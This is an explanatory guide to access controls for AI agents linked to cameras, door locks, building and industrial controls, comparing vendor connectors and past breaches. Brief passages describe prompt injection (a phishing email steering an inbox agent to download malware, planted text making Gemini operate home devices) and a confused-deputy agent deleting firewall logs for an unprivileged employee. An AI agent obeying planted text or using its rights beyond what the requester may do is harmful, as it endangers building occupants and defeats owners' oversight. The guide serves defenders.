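# Access controls for AI agents connected to cameras, sensors and physical infrastructure

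## How AI agents connect to physical equipment

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions through tools, without a person directing each step. For example, if a facilities manager types that a meeting room is too warm, an agent can lower the room's target temperature, which changes how a fan runs. The agent reaches the fan through a connector, which is software that lets it read from or command another system. Some connectors work with a single product's programming interface (API). Others follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared message format that the AI company Anthropic popularised from November 2024. According to *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a security guide from the US National Security Agency (NSA), MCP is now the de facto standard for this kind of link.

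The physical systems that AI agents connect to are called operational technology (OT). These are programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment, including industrial controls, building systems and door locks. Anyone who grants an agent access to OT needs to know which components between the request and the machine check who is making the request and what that person or program is allowed to do. There are usually fewer of these checks than the number of components would suggest.

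### The equipment

Most operational technology (OT) already runs automatically, using a loop described in the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to a controller, the device that directly runs equipment such as a pump, valve or fan. In industry, this is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC). The controller compares the value with a setpoint, the target value, and adjusts a motor or valve to reduce the difference. The loop repeats every few milliseconds or every few minutes, depending on the process. People mostly intervene by changing the setpoint.

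A building management system is the software and controllers that run a building's heating, ventilation, lighting and related equipment. In NIST's example, a sensor reports the temperature to a building controller, and if the value is outside the setpoints, the controller signals a unit in the duct to raise or lower the airflow. Doors use a separate control loop, in which a reader passes badge data to a door controller, an access control server approves or refuses the badge, and the lock opens or stays shut.

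A video management system is the software that stores camera footage and controls who may view, export or delete it. An agent with permissions in this system can expose or erase recordings, though it can't move machinery.

Hazardous processes also have a safety system, which shuts the process down when it becomes dangerous, even if the normal controls would keep it running. Engineers traditionally kept the two physically and logically separate so that a failure in one would leave the other working. NIST notes that some modern designs let them communicate, and that some vendors sell both in a single device. In a plant with such a design, somebody has to verify that an agent with access to the normal controls cannot also reach the safety system.

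### One command, hop by hop

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorization establishes whether that party may do what it asks. A door system authenticates a badge by recognising it, but keeps the door locked if the badge is not authorized for that room. An agent authenticates with a credential, which may be a password, a key, a certificate or a token. Tokens are usually short-lived and carry stated permissions. The most basic division among permissions is between read access, which lets the holder see data, and write access, which lets the holder change a value, a setting or the state of a device.

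Suppose the manager asks for the meeting room to be cooler. The application checks the manager's login and whether the manager may use the agent, then passes the text to the AI model, which checks neither identity nor permission. The model turns the text into a structured request for one of its tools to set the room's setpoint to 21 °C. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the model itself chooses which tool to call. The MCP tools specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny such a call.

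Client software in the application sends the request on to the connector, which in MCP is a program called a server. The first automatic check on the request can happen here. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the manager signs in to a separate authorization server, which issues a token for this one connector with a stated set of permissions. The connector must verify that the token was issued for it. The connector returns a "401" error if the token is invalid or expired, and should return a "403" if the token is valid but has too few permissions.

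A 403 response can lead to wider access, because client software acting for a user should respond to it by requesting a new token with more permissions. The strength of the control therefore depends heavily on who approves that request. If the connector does not state which permissions an operation needs, the client requests every permission on the connector's published list. That list should be minimal, but whoever built the connector decides how long it is.

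Authorization is optional in MCP. A connector that communicates with the agent locally, through a program's standard input and output, should not use MCP's authorization process and should instead take its credentials from its environment, where an administrator has stored them. The NSA reports that many implementations omit authentication entirely, and that those that include it often fail to separate reading from creating, changing and deleting.

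The connector then passes the request to the building management system, which may not see that the manager made it. An MCP connector must not accept or forward tokens meant for another system, so it needs its own credential for the building system. The building system authenticates the account behind that credential and applies the rights assigned to it. If every user's requests go through one shared account, the building system records the same name whether the manager, a temporary worker or an intruder typed the request. If that account can change every setpoint in the building, so can the agent, unless something earlier in the chain blocks the request. The NSA describes this pattern of broad access in a connector for the code-hosting service GitHub. Users gave the connector blanket access to act for them, so its tools could read and write across private and public code stores. This enabled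 malicious or compromised tools to copy private material into public view.

An owner can put a policy gateway at this point in the connection. The gateway sits outside the AI model, checks each request against fixed rules and blocks any that break them, such as a request for a temperature setpoint below 18 °C. The rules apply regardless of what led the model to make the request.

Finally, the building management system writes the new setpoint of 21 °C to the controller, often over a protocol that doesn't verify who sent the command. The controller compares the setpoint with the sensor's reading and speeds up the fan. The fan motor responds to an electrical signal, with no checks on that wire.

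A reading travels the other way. The sensor sends 23.4 °C to the controller, which passes it to the building management system. That system checks that the connector's account has read access, and the connector then returns the value to the model, which writes a reply to the manager. The permission check controls who may see the number, but on many building networks no component verifies that the number came from the sensor. The reading also arrives with other text, such as a room name or a comment on an alarm, and the model receives that text alongside the manager's words.

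### The Purdue levels

Engineers use the Purdue Model to sort equipment and networks into levels, from physical devices such as fans up to office computers. The version below follows *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, which together represent seven countries.

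- **Level 0:** field devices, such as sensors, valves and motors.
- **Level 1:** local controllers, including PLCs.
- **Level 2:** supervision of a single process or production line, including operators' screens.
- **Level 3:** supervision of a whole site, including the databases that store process history.
- **Levels 4 and 5:** business and enterprise networks.

The manager's application runs at level 4 or 5, or in a vendor's cloud beyond them, and the new setpoint has to reach level 1 to take effect. CISA places language models typically at the top two levels, where they may work on data exported from the control network. A one-way gateway enforces this separation with hardware or a network arrangement that lets data leave the control network but lets nothing in. An agent above the gateway could tell the manager that the room is at 23.4 °C but could not cool it.

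### Control protocols without authentication

Where commands do reach equipment, the final connection is often the least secure. Modbus, a common industrial protocol, carries commands without authentication, as the security vendor OPSWAT points out. A Modbus device cannot distinguish the real control software from any other machine that sends it a well-formed message. BACnet, the usual protocol in building systems, has had a similar problem. Tenable's *CVE-2026-32666* (2026), a March 2026 vulnerability record, concerns WebCTRL, a building management product that inherits BACnet's lack of authentication at the network layer and adds no check of its own. Anyone with access to the network could send false messages that the server or its controllers might treat as genuine.

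An addendum from ASHRAE (2024), the engineering society that maintains BACnet, adds authentication and authorization to the standard. But revising the standard doesn't add these protections to a controller installed fifteen years ago.

Secure versions of several industrial protocols have existed since the early 2000s, but industry has made little use of them. CISA interviewed operators in water, transport, chemicals, energy and food to find out why, and published the results on 10 February 2026, as MeriTalk reported. Most of the reasons given in Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* are practical. Upgrading a component can cost as much as the component itself. Operators feared that an expired certificate might cause equipment to drop a critical safety message. Some protection messages in electrical systems must arrive within 3 milliseconds, and operators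 doubted that older devices could verify a digital signature in that time. One partial solution is to keep the old protocol and put a gateway in front of it to authenticate traffic between network segments, although devices behind the gateway still trust each other's messages without authentication.

An agent's permissions in the connector or the building management system apply only to traffic that passes through them. If the agent's host machine also has a direct network route to the controllers, a read-only account on the building management system does very little to limit what the agent can do.

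### Least privilege, prompt injection and the confused deputy

The standard remedy for accounts with broad access is least privilege, which means granting only the access a task needs, for only as long as it needs it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a guide by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, gives the example of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the user who asked. The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out much of what vendors now offer for buildings and plants.

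Broad access matters more for an agent than for ordinary software because other people's text can steer an agent. Prompt injection is text or other content in an agent's input that the agent wrongly treats as instructions. In an example from the same guide, an attacker puts such text in a phishing email, causing an agent that monitors the inbox to download malware. The attacker doesn't need an account on any system, only a way to get text into the agent's input.

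A confused deputy is a trusted program that is led to use its own rights for someone who lacks them. Prompt injection can cause this, but so can an ordinary request. ASD's ACSC describes a hypothetical agent that installs software patches and has broad write access to company devices. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it and no component checks the employee's. The same failure could happen with the shared account on the building management system, where a visitor with no rights over the ventilation could change it by asking an agent that has them.

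### Why physical access differs from access to files

An administrator can reverse a setpoint change as easily as any other database entry, but the physical effects that occurred before then may not be reversible. For example, a deleted file can be restored from a backup, but chemicals that a pump has already emptied into a river cannot be recovered by restoring the old setpoint.

A language model usually takes seconds to respond, which is far too slow for the faster control loops, so there it can at most adjust the controller's targets. But an agent can still issue changes faster than an operator can follow them. CISA warns that where AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators become aware of them, and it advises limiting active control by AI without a person in the loop. It also says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions"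 in operational technology (OT).

Stopping a misbehaving program is the office computing practice that is hardest to apply to physical equipment. In an office, an administrator can usually kill the program and restart the machine. NIST observes that many industrial processes run continuously, that operators often have to plan outages days or weeks ahead, and that rebooting a component is usually not acceptable. Losing the ability to monitor a process can also cause damage. In NIST's example, a communications fault leaves power grid operators without monitoring or control, a large generating unit goes offline, and the imbalance spreads, causing widespread blackouts.

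This complicates revocation, which means withdrawing access so that it stops working everywhere it was accepted. Cutting an agent off from a file store at once is nearly always right, but with a pump or a furnace, somebody has to decide beforehand what the equipment will do when the commands stop. The equipment's safe state, the condition it should return to when control is lost or withdrawn, depends on the process. A burner should normally shut off, while a cooling pump may have to keep running. NIST's guide treats any security measure that impairs safety as unacceptable, and this applies to an emergency cut-off for an agent.

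## What access agents have to cameras and door systems

By late 2026, some connectors for security systems let an agent unlock a door or switch off a camera, while others only let it search a manual. A connector's name doesn't show what it lets an agent do. Vendors also tend to leave out the information that someone granting access most needs, such as whose account the agent acts under and what it can do by default.

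### Connectors that only search documentation

Avigilon, the Motorola Solutions brand behind the Alta line of cloud-managed security products, offers connectors that don't link to a customer's equipment. Its *Alta Video MCP connection*, last updated on 16 July 2026, describes the connector as an informational tool for the product's API documentation. An agent can use it to find out how to add a user, but not to add one, run a report or change a setting. *Alta Protect MCP connection*, which covers a product for sensors and alarm zones, repeats this description and gives the same server address.

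Confusingly, Avigilon then suggests test questions that no manual could answer. It tells customers to ask for a list of cameras that are online or offline, the live status of door access points, and the zones that are armed. An agent with only the manuals might decline to answer, or it might give a fluent answer that isn't based on any data from the building.

The set-up process is a better guide to whether a connector can read a customer's own cameras. A cloud connector that does so needs a key or a login to identify the customer, whereas Avigilon asks only for a web address. A buyer can also ask the connector for a fact that only the live system holds, such as the name of a camera installed last week, and compare the answer with the management console.

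Rhombus, an American vendor of cloud-managed cameras and door controllers, labels one connector an "action surface" and another, for developer documentation, a "knowledge surface". But the hosted connector described in Rhombus' *MCP* provides both documentation search and real-time data from the customer's account. Approval for a "documentation connector" should therefore name the exact server address.

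### What the live connectors allow

Genetec, a Canadian company, sells Security Center, a platform that combines video management, door control, intrusion detection and intercoms. On 18 November 2026, it launched a connector for assistants such as Microsoft Copilot, Claude and ChatGPT. According to the company's announcement, published in French by Begeek as *Genetec lance le connecteur MCP de Security Center* (2026), administrators set the permissions and decide whether the agent may only view information or also act. The agent gets predefined tools, but not unrestricted access to Security Center's development kit or direct access to database operations. Users remain responsible for approving sensitive actions.

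These are Genetec's claims about its own product. Genetec doesn't say which actions count as sensitive, whether Security Center itself enforces the approval, or which account the agent uses. It also doesn't say whether the agent can watch live video or open a door.

The first version concentrates on installation and configuration, where write access can have wide effects. An agent can apply configuration templates to hundreds of devices from a single request. In another of Genetec's examples, an administrator supplies a floor plan and asks the agent to create an area containing all the doors on the plan without changing existing configurations. That restriction appears to be part of the request. If so, it depends on the AI model following it, and a buyer should ask whether anything outside the model would stop a change to an existing door.

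Rhombus is more explicit about doors. Glama's *Rhombus MCP Server*, a directory entry for the vendor's official connector, lists tools for unlocking a door remotely, starting and ending a lockdown, and creating rules for a door controller. An agent can also create a schedule exception, which overrides a door's normal locking hours on chosen dates. If the agent later updates an exception with dates and a locked or unlocked state but no hours, the connector applies that state to the entire day. An agent asked to move a delivery to Thursday could therefore leave the loading door unlocked until midnight.

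The same connector lets an agent take live snapshots, retrieve saved clips and list which badge holders may use which doors. The agent can also send any question about a camera's picture to an AI vision model, which returns an answer. One tool schedules prompts to run repeatedly, so an agent can set up monitoring that continues after the original conversation.

The connector requires a Rhombus API key. Rhombus advises in its authentication guide that if the system refuses a call for lack of permission, the user who owns the key needs a broader role, so the key appears to carry that user's rights. A broader role would give both the user and the agent more access, when the agent may have needed only one more permission.

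Agent DVR, video management software from iSpyConnect, has the clearest documentation of its defaults, which give AI agents broad access. iSpyConnect's *Integrations* explains that every current server runs a local connector, which is on by default. On the owner's own network, the connector needs no login unless the owner has turned on a setting called Protect API. With that setting on, the AI agent must use an administrator's username and password, so neither option limits it to narrow access.

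The cloud version separates permissions better, asking the user to sign in and grant viewing, control and rules individually. An agent using either version can view recordings, take live snapshots, and disable a camera or change its recording mode. It can't delete recordings, change server configuration or add devices. The ban on deletion protects existing footage, but an agent that disables a camera before an incident leaves the same gap in the evidence as deleting the footage would.

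Some of Agent DVR's permissions allow more than their names suggest. An agent with control permission can group cameras, and those groups also determine which cameras a restricted user can see, so grouping cameras for convenience could hide one from a guard. An agent with rules permission can create rules that run on the server even when no agent is connected, including ones that call a web address or operate a smart plug. Owners can see and delete these rules in one list, and time-limited rules are deleted automatically.

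Other companies also build connectors on top of a vendor's API. *Connect Verkada to Claude* (Talekar) advertises a hosted service from the integration company Truto for Verkada, another seller of cloud-managed cameras and door systems. The service lets an agent automate site access, review licence plate data and handle footage. Truto also offers access events and audit logs. Serval, which sells IT automation, reports a live demonstration in which a one-line prompt produced an automation that deactivated a person's access card within seconds. In another demonstration, a request for building access went to an approver first, and the access expired automatically after a set time.

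An administrator who has reviewed only the vendor's official connector may miss the access that third-party connectors provide. Zapier's connector for Rhombus, for example, can create a shared live stream, reboot a camera or toggle the privacy mode that hides its picture.

The table compares the products. "Unstated" means that the published descriptions do not settle the point, and administrators should ask the vendor about it.

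| | Genetec Security Center | Avigilon Alta | Rhombus official connector | Agent DVR | Verkada through Truto or Serval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **View live video** | Unstated | No | Yes, snapshots and links | Yes, snapshots | Unstated |
| **Search footage** | Unstated | No | Yes | Yes | Truto advertises footage review |
| **Identify people** | Unstated | No | Badge holders and number plates; naming faces unstated | Enrolled faces and number plates | Plate data and access events; faces unstated |
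| **Export or delete recordings** | Unstated, though no direct database access | No | Retrieves saved clips; deletion unclear | Links to clips; cannot delete | Unstated |
| **Change settings** | Yes, if an administrator allows actions | No | Yes | Can disable cameras and change recording and detection; no server configuration | Serval advertises camera settings |
| **Open doors** | Unstated | No | Yes | No door control listed | Serval advertises granting access and deactivating cards |
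| **Account used** | Unstated | None mentioned | Apparently the API key owner's | Local: none, or an administrator's; cloud: the subscriber's | Unstated |
| **On by default** | Unstated | No, the user adds it | No, it needs a key | Local: yes; cloud: no | Unstated |

### Writing permissions out one by one

A vendor can publish the exact permissions its integration needs. Cobalt Robotics, which runs security robots, does this for customers who use Genetec. Its *Required permissions for the Genetec API user* lists the individual privileges customers should grant to a dedicated account, such as viewing door properties, acknowledging alarms and reading reports on door activity. Cobalt says it doesn't need every permission in a category unless it asks for them. The list doesn't include permission to unlock doors, export video or delete recordings.

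A customer can compare such a list of permissions with the work the robot will do. For example, Cobalt needs permission to play back recorded video only if its robot can't reach some of the doors it should monitor, so a site where the robot can reach every door could refuse that permission.

But Cobalt also recommends granting the optional permissions from the beginning because that is simpler for the installer. These include rights to play sounds and send messages and emails, which Cobalt doesn't currently need but might use later. Granting them before they are needed goes against the principle of least privilege.

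The video management system then has to resolve those permissions when an account belongs to more than one role. According to Milestone's *Overall Security tab (roles)*, each role in its XProtect software can allow or deny a permission, and a denial in one role overrules an allowance in another. If an agent's account belongs to an investigators' role that allows video export and an agents' role that denies it, the agent can't export video, even if a colleague later adds the account to a third role that allows export.

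XProtect has more specific permissions than just viewing and acting. An administrator can grant live viewing without playback, or playback without export. Deleting recordings and lifting privacy masks, which cover parts of the picture, each have their own permission. The overall camera permissions apply to every camera, so to give an agent only the lobby camera, the administrator has to leave them unset and grant access on that camera individually.

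In XProtect, the "Read" permission grants much more on the management server than on a camera. For a camera, it lets a user see that the device exists, and live video requires another permission. For the management server, Milestone calls "Read" a highly privileged administrative permission that gives access to sensitive data, including credentials configured in the system. An administrator who ticks "Read" everywhere, expecting to create a harmless account, could give an agent the passwords to other equipment.

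### The 2021 Verkada breach

The worst known example of broad access to cameras is the March 2021 breach of Verkada, which involved no AI agent. An intruder reached a server that Verkada's support staff used for maintenance on customers' cameras. The server gave administrator-level access across customers, so the intruder did not have to break into each organisation separately. The intruder had access for about two days.

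The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later put the number of exposed live cameras at more than 150,000, including cameras in psychiatric hospitals and women's health clinics. The intruder also obtained recorded footage, customers' addresses and Wi-Fi credentials. Verkada's own investigation concluded that the intruder had viewed video or images from 97 customers. The rights on the server covered far more than that, and they are the better measure of what the company had put at risk.

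According to the FTC, Verkada learned of the intrusion only after the intruder told the press. Former employees told Bloomberg that more than 100 people at the company had similarly broad access. Even before the intrusion, many employees could see inside customers' buildings when their work didn't require it.

On 30 August 2024 the FTC announced a complaint against Verkada and a proposed settlement. The FTC alleged that Verkada had failed to use reasonable security, including strong passwords, encryption of customer data and adequate network controls, and had misled customers about its practices. The order required a comprehensive information security programme, with independent assessments every two years for 20 years. It also barred Verkada from misrepresenting its privacy and security practices, and required it to tell the FTC about security incidents that it reports to other government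 bodies. Verkada agreed to pay $2.95 million, but that penalty was for marketing emails that allegedly broke US spam law, and the FTC did not fine it separately for the exposure of the cameras.

Verkada now lists a support setting that lets customers give its staff temporary access to their accounts. The same arrangement would suit an outside company's agent, because the customer decides whether to grant access and the access ends after a time.

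Hosted connectors could recreate the concentration of access that made the breach so large. A company that stores working keys for hundreds of customers' camera systems is an attractive target even if each key is properly limited. Installers pose a similar risk. SecurityInfoWatch's *Brivo Introduces MCP Server for Security System Integrators* (2026) describes a connector from the door-system vendor Brivo that lets installers' AI assistants analyse customer accounts and monitor equipment. An installer's agent may therefore be monitoring a building's door system even though the owner never connected one.

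### Why viewing video needs strict limits

The Verkada intruder did serious harm largely by viewing footage. Video can show when a guard leaves a desk, who visits a clinic, or what an employee types on a keypad. Door records add names and times. Rhombus's connector can list the people who may unlock each door remotely, and an attacker could use this list to choose whose account to steal. An administrator can withdraw an agent's access afterwards, but can't undo what someone has already seen or recover every copy of a recording.

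Agents also remove a practical limit on surveillance, the time it takes a person to watch footage. Agent DVR can give an agent a whole day from one camera as a timeline of frames, so someone can ask about one employee's movements in seconds. iSpyConnect's *Works with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini* says that the company uploads nothing in advance and that the assistant requests only the frames it needs. With a cloud model, those frames still go to another company.

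A read-only connector can also give other people access. PyPI's *spot-ai-mcp* describes an unofficial connector for Spot AI cameras that is "read-only by design", yet one of its tools generates links for watching live video. If such a link works without a further login, anyone the agent emails it to can watch the video. Administrators should find out how long these links last and who can open them.

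Privacy law limits this access even where the software permits it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), footage of identifiable people is personal data. The organisation running the cameras needs a lawful basis and a specific purpose for using it, and may use only as much as that purpose requires. A shop that keeps footage to investigate theft can't automatically share it with an agent that rates staff. If an AI provider processes frames on the organisation's behalf, the two need a contract covering the processing. Large-scale, systematic monitoring of public areas also requires an impact assessment beforehand. Home users can be covered too, since the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that data protection law applies to a household camera filming a public street.

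The GDPR sets stricter rules for software that identifies people by their bodies or faces. Ordinary video isn't automatically biometric data, but processing it to recognise a particular face generally brings it into a specially protected category, and the organisation then needs explicit consent or another narrow exception.

The EU's AI Act adds bans, which have applied since 2 February 2025. Companies may not build face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from security footage. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may not use live face recognition in public places, except for a few listed purposes.

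These bans are hard to enforce with connector permissions alone. Rhombus has a tool that answers questions about a camera's view, and one of its documented examples is counting the treadmills in use at a gym. The same permission appears to let a manager ask which employee looks angry, which could fall under the emotion ban. An organisation using such a tool needs to limit which questions can be asked as well as which cameras can be used.

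The United States has no general federal law of this kind, so the rules depend largely on the state. Illinois has the best-known biometric statute, which requires a company to inform people and obtain a written release before it scans their face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Since an amendment in August 2024, repeated scans of the same person by the same method count as one violation. The FTC can also act against unfair uses. In December 2023 it announced a settlement barring the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years, after false matches led staff to accuse innocent customers.

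Agent DVR's control permission lets an agent turn on face recognition. If a business in Illinois grants that permission, one loosely worded request could lead the agent to start collecting face scans before anyone has asked the people on camera for a release.

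## What access agents have to building and home systems

Commercial building platforms let outside software read sensors and control heating, ventilation and lighting, and some vendors now encourage customers to connect AI agents to their platforms. The best documented of these platforms has separate permissions for reading a value and for changing it. On home platforms, the owner usually picks which devices an assistant can use, and the assistant can then both read and control those devices.

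### Commercial building platforms

KODE Labs sells KODE OS, a cloud platform that connects equipment in many buildings to one system. It treats each sensor reading, setpoint or switch as a "point". According to KODE Labs' *Command and control points*, administrators can make each point writable or read-only. For example, an owner could leave a meeting room's setpoint writable but make the main fan's speed read-only, so that no account could change the speed through KODE OS.

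Each account also has a role. According to KODE Labs' *Permissions* (2025), the "Get points" permission lets a user see values and "Write points" lets a user send commands. KODE Labs' *Apps (KODE OS)* explains that an administrator can restrict a role to assigned buildings and cap how long its overrides last. The documented limits don't include a list of allowed points, so an agent with "Write points" can apparently change every writable point in its assigned buildings.

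An agent denied the "Write points" permission in KODE OS may still be able to move equipment. Schedules and functional tests also write to points, so an agent that can edit schedules or start a test could change equipment indirectly. Another permission allows mass writes, which change many points across all the buildings an account can reach, and few agents are likely to need it. As in XProtect, some permissions labelled "Read" allow more than viewing data. One allows users to create public links to dashboards, and another allows them to place phone calls about events.

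How long a command lasts depends on its type. KODE OS follows the BACnet protocol's system of 16 priority levels, with level 1 the highest. A point takes the value at the highest level in use. If an agent overrides a room's setpoint for two hours, KODE OS typically writes the value at level 8, where it takes precedence over any schedule at a lower priority, and removes it when the time is up. The "Set" command usually changes a fallback value instead, which applies only when all 16 levels are empty. If an agent uses "Set" in the afternoon, the command might have no effect until a schedule ends that evening, when the room would change to the new value with nobody watching. Users can also mark a command as permanent, so it could remain in effect after the agent loses access.

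KODE Labs' *One API. Complete Context. AI-Ready by Design* advertises an assistant that answers questions about a building and an "Agent Builder" for triggering workflows and automating responses. It doesn't specify which role an agent acts under or whether an agent can write to points. A buyer needs to know both. An agent with the Super Admin role would typically see every building in the portfolio.

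Siemens's Building X platform sets access by partition, a group that can contain several buildings. Software logs in as a "machine user", an account meant for programs. According to Siemens's *Building X Openness documentation*, a machine user gets a role, which determines what it can do, and one or more partitions. To limit an agent to one building, the owner therefore needs a partition containing only that building.

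Through Siemens' *Operations API*, a program can read points or send commands, such as changing a thermostat's setpoint or opening a valve. Siemens' *Building X APIs* lists the two together, so the owner has to check that an agent's role lets it read points without sending commands. Building X also has APIs for fire and intrusion systems, and a machine user can use its partitions with other APIs on the platform. A role that is too broad could therefore give a heating agent access to other systems.

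Siemens' *Working with AI and APIs* describes an MCP connector that, like Avigilon's, only supplies API documentation. In the accompanying tutorial, however, the AI model writes a program that logs in with the customer's credentials, lists the available buildings and retrieves readings from a device. If an agent can also run that program, it has all the access of the machine user, so whoever approves the connector should check whether the agent can run code and where the credentials are.

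Johnson Controls (2025) documents an API for Metasys, its system for running a building's mechanical and electrical equipment. The company doesn't support the API on the Metasys edition for validated environments, such as drug factories that must prove their conditions stay within set limits, and tells customers not to try it there.

Elevators are starting to appear on these platforms too. KODE Labs added an elevator integration in January 2026 (*Integrations Drop*, 2026). An owner should check whether it can send commands or only read data, because integrations on the same platform differ. For example, the integration described in KODE Labs' *Genetec Security Center* can show that a door is locked but can't unlock it.

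### Home platforms

Home Assistant is open-source software that runs household devices from many manufacturers. In May, it announced an interface that gives language models access to the same devices and abilities as its built-in assistant, Assist (Home Assistant, 2024). The owner chooses separately what to expose to Assist, Google Assistant and Alexa. According to Home Assistant's *Exposing entities to Assist*, this is meant to prevent voice commands from accidentally operating sensitive devices such as locks and garage doors.

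Home Assistant doesn't describe a way to expose a lock for reading only. But owners choose what to expose by "entity", which is an individual reading or function, and one device can have several. An owner who wants an assistant to report whether the front door is shut could expose the door's contact sensor and not the lock.

Sources disagree about which entities Home Assistant exposes to an assistant by default. *Best practices with Assist*, from the project's documentation, describes every entity as opt-in and advises exposing as few as possible. In *Programmatically manage exposed entities for Assist/Ollama (WebSocket API)*, a user on the project's forum reported more than 300 entities exposed by default. One forum post is weak evidence, and that installation may have had unusual settings. Owners can check what their own system exposes in the "Expose" tab before they connect a model.

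Home Assistant's list has limits. Developers of custom integrations can build interfaces that give a model more advanced access than Assist has. An owner can also set filters for Google Assistant in a configuration file, but the on-screen controls then stop working for those entities, according to Nabu Casa, which runs Home Assistant's cloud service. Devices that the owner has linked to Google Home or Alexa through the manufacturer's app don't go through Home Assistant, so its list can't restrict them. A review of a home's access therefore needs to include each assistant's own device list, particularly because researchers have used planted text to make Google's Gemini assistant operate household devices.

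openHAB, another open-source home platform, has an official MCP connector with cautious defaults. Every connection needs a token. Access to the full programming interface, including operations that can destroy data or settings, is off until the owner enables it, and so is the ability to run scripts. Both are single switches, so an owner who needs one extra operation from the full interface would have to turn on all of them.

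### Google's data centre cooling

Google gave an AI system write access to data centre cooling several years before language models could operate buildings. In 2016, Google and its AI lab DeepMind built a system that recommended settings, which operators reviewed and applied. The operators found this took too much effort and asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the next version, which controlled the cooling directly.

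Every five minutes, the system sent readings from thousands of sensors to neural networks in the cloud. The networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system discarded actions it had low confidence in and any that broke the operators' safety limits, then chose those that would use the least energy. It sent these to the data centre, where the local control system checked them against separate limits before carrying them out.

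The on-site check is the most useful part of the design for anyone granting access to an agent. If a fault or an intruder altered the cloud system, the local controls could still reject a setting outside their own limits. They would accept a harmful setting within those limits, so the protection depends on how well the operators chose the limits. Google deliberately kept them narrow at first, which reduced the energy savings, and planned to widen them as the technology matured.

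Even within a narrow range, the system surprised its operators. One said it had learned to produce colder water than normal in winter, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. The result was welcome, but it shows that limits need to cover settings operators would never choose themselves.

Operators could leave AI control at any time and return the cooling to conventional on-site rules. If the AI system violated a safety limit, the controls would automatically switch to a neutral state. Google designed these transfers to be smooth because a sudden change can disturb the equipment. The arrangement works only if building owners keep the conventional controls in working order after installing an agent.

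Gamble and Gao report that savings rose from 12% when direct control began to around 30% nine months later. These savings are in the energy used per unit of cooling, compared with performance before AI control, so the data centre's total electricity use fell by much less than 30%. The figures are Google's own, and the company didn't publish how often the local controls rejected an action or how often operators took over. Those rates would have been better evidence of whether the safeguards worked.

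Google's system was also easier to restrict than an agent that takes requests in ordinary language. Its inputs were sensor readings, and its outputs were equipment settings that engineers could check against fixed limits. False readings could have misled it, but it read no emails or maintenance notes in which an outsider could plant instructions.

It is unclear whether Google still uses direct control. Data Centre Magazine (2026) reported in January that Google's system makes recommendations for people to review and carry out, with more automation planned. Google may have returned to the earlier arrangement, or the magazine may have been describing a different system. Other companies offer direct control. *Maximize resilience and token throughput across your AI factory infrastructure* describes Phaidra's autonomous control for AI data centres, which includes an agent for liquid cooling.

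According to Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026), more data centres are using AI to optimise cooling and are reporting double-digit savings. Uptime warns that these figures aren't always comparable and may not predict what another site would save. The industry's best-known figure, a cut of up to 40% in Google's cooling energy, dates from 2016, when people still applied the AI's recommendations. So an owner may get much of the benefit by giving an agent only read access, if staff have time to make the changes it recommends.

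### The Target breach

The intruders who breached the American retailer Target in 2013 used a login belonging to a refrigeration and heating contractor, Fazio Mechanical Services. It wasn't a login to heating controls, although people often retell the breach as a break-in through the air conditioning. The contractor's owner, Fazio, said in *Statement on Target data breach* that the company did not remotely monitor or control Target's heating, cooling or refrigeration, and that its connection was only for electronic billing, submitting contracts and managing projects. A former Target employee told Krebs on Security (2014) that nearly all of the retailer's contractors used an external billing system and a portal for projects and contracts.

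From the contractor's account, the intruders reached Target's tills and stole details of about 40 million payment cards, along with personal information on up to 70 million customers, according to the US Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). The committee's staff worked from press reports and expert analyses, and couldn't establish how the intruders got from the account to the payment systems. They concluded that Target had apparently failed to isolate its most sensitive systems and to act on several automated warnings. A former manager said Target rarely required low-level contractors to use two-factor authentication, which adds a second proof of identity to the password.

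In a 2017 settlement with US states, Target agreed to separate cardholder data from the rest of its network and tighten access controls, including through two-factor authentication.

Stricter permissions on Target's heating equipment would not have stopped this breach, because Fazio had no remote access to that equipment. Equipment permissions might also fail to stop a breach through a contractor's agent that only submits invoices. Even if the agent has narrow permissions in the invoicing system, the owner needs to know which other systems an intruder could reach from there.

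### The KNX lockouts

In 2021, a German engineering firm lost contact with hundreds of devices it had installed in a client's office building, including light switches, motion detectors and shutter controllers. The devices used KNX, a building automation standard common in Europe. According to Dark Reading's *Lights Out* (2021), intruders had wiped three-quarters of the devices and locked them with a password feature meant to prevent unauthorised changes. For several weeks, the firm had to turn the lights on and off with the central circuit breakers, until the security company Limes Security recovered the password and the firm could reprogram the devices.

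The intruders got in through an unprotected connection open to the internet. The building's system kept no logs, so investigators couldn't tell who was responsible, and the intruders left no ransom note to explain their motive. Device manufacturers couldn't retrieve the password, but the intruders had used the same one on every device, which made recovery much easier for Limes.

In *Setting or activating the BCU key by a "Cyber Attack"* (2022), the equipment manufacturer ABB told customers never to make KNX installations directly accessible from the internet without a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that admits only authorised users. A later CISA advisory repeated the KNX Association's recommendation that installers set the device password on every project, including finished ones, and give it to the building's owner. Once the password is set, an intruder can't simply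 choose a new one. If the owner has it, the building doesn't depend on one installer to make changes.

The intruders did far more damage by reprogramming the devices than they could have by switching lights on and off. An agent that adjusts lighting doesn't need to be able to reprogram devices. If an installer connects an agent to the software used to program KNX devices, the owner should treat this as giving the agent much more access than permission to dim a room.

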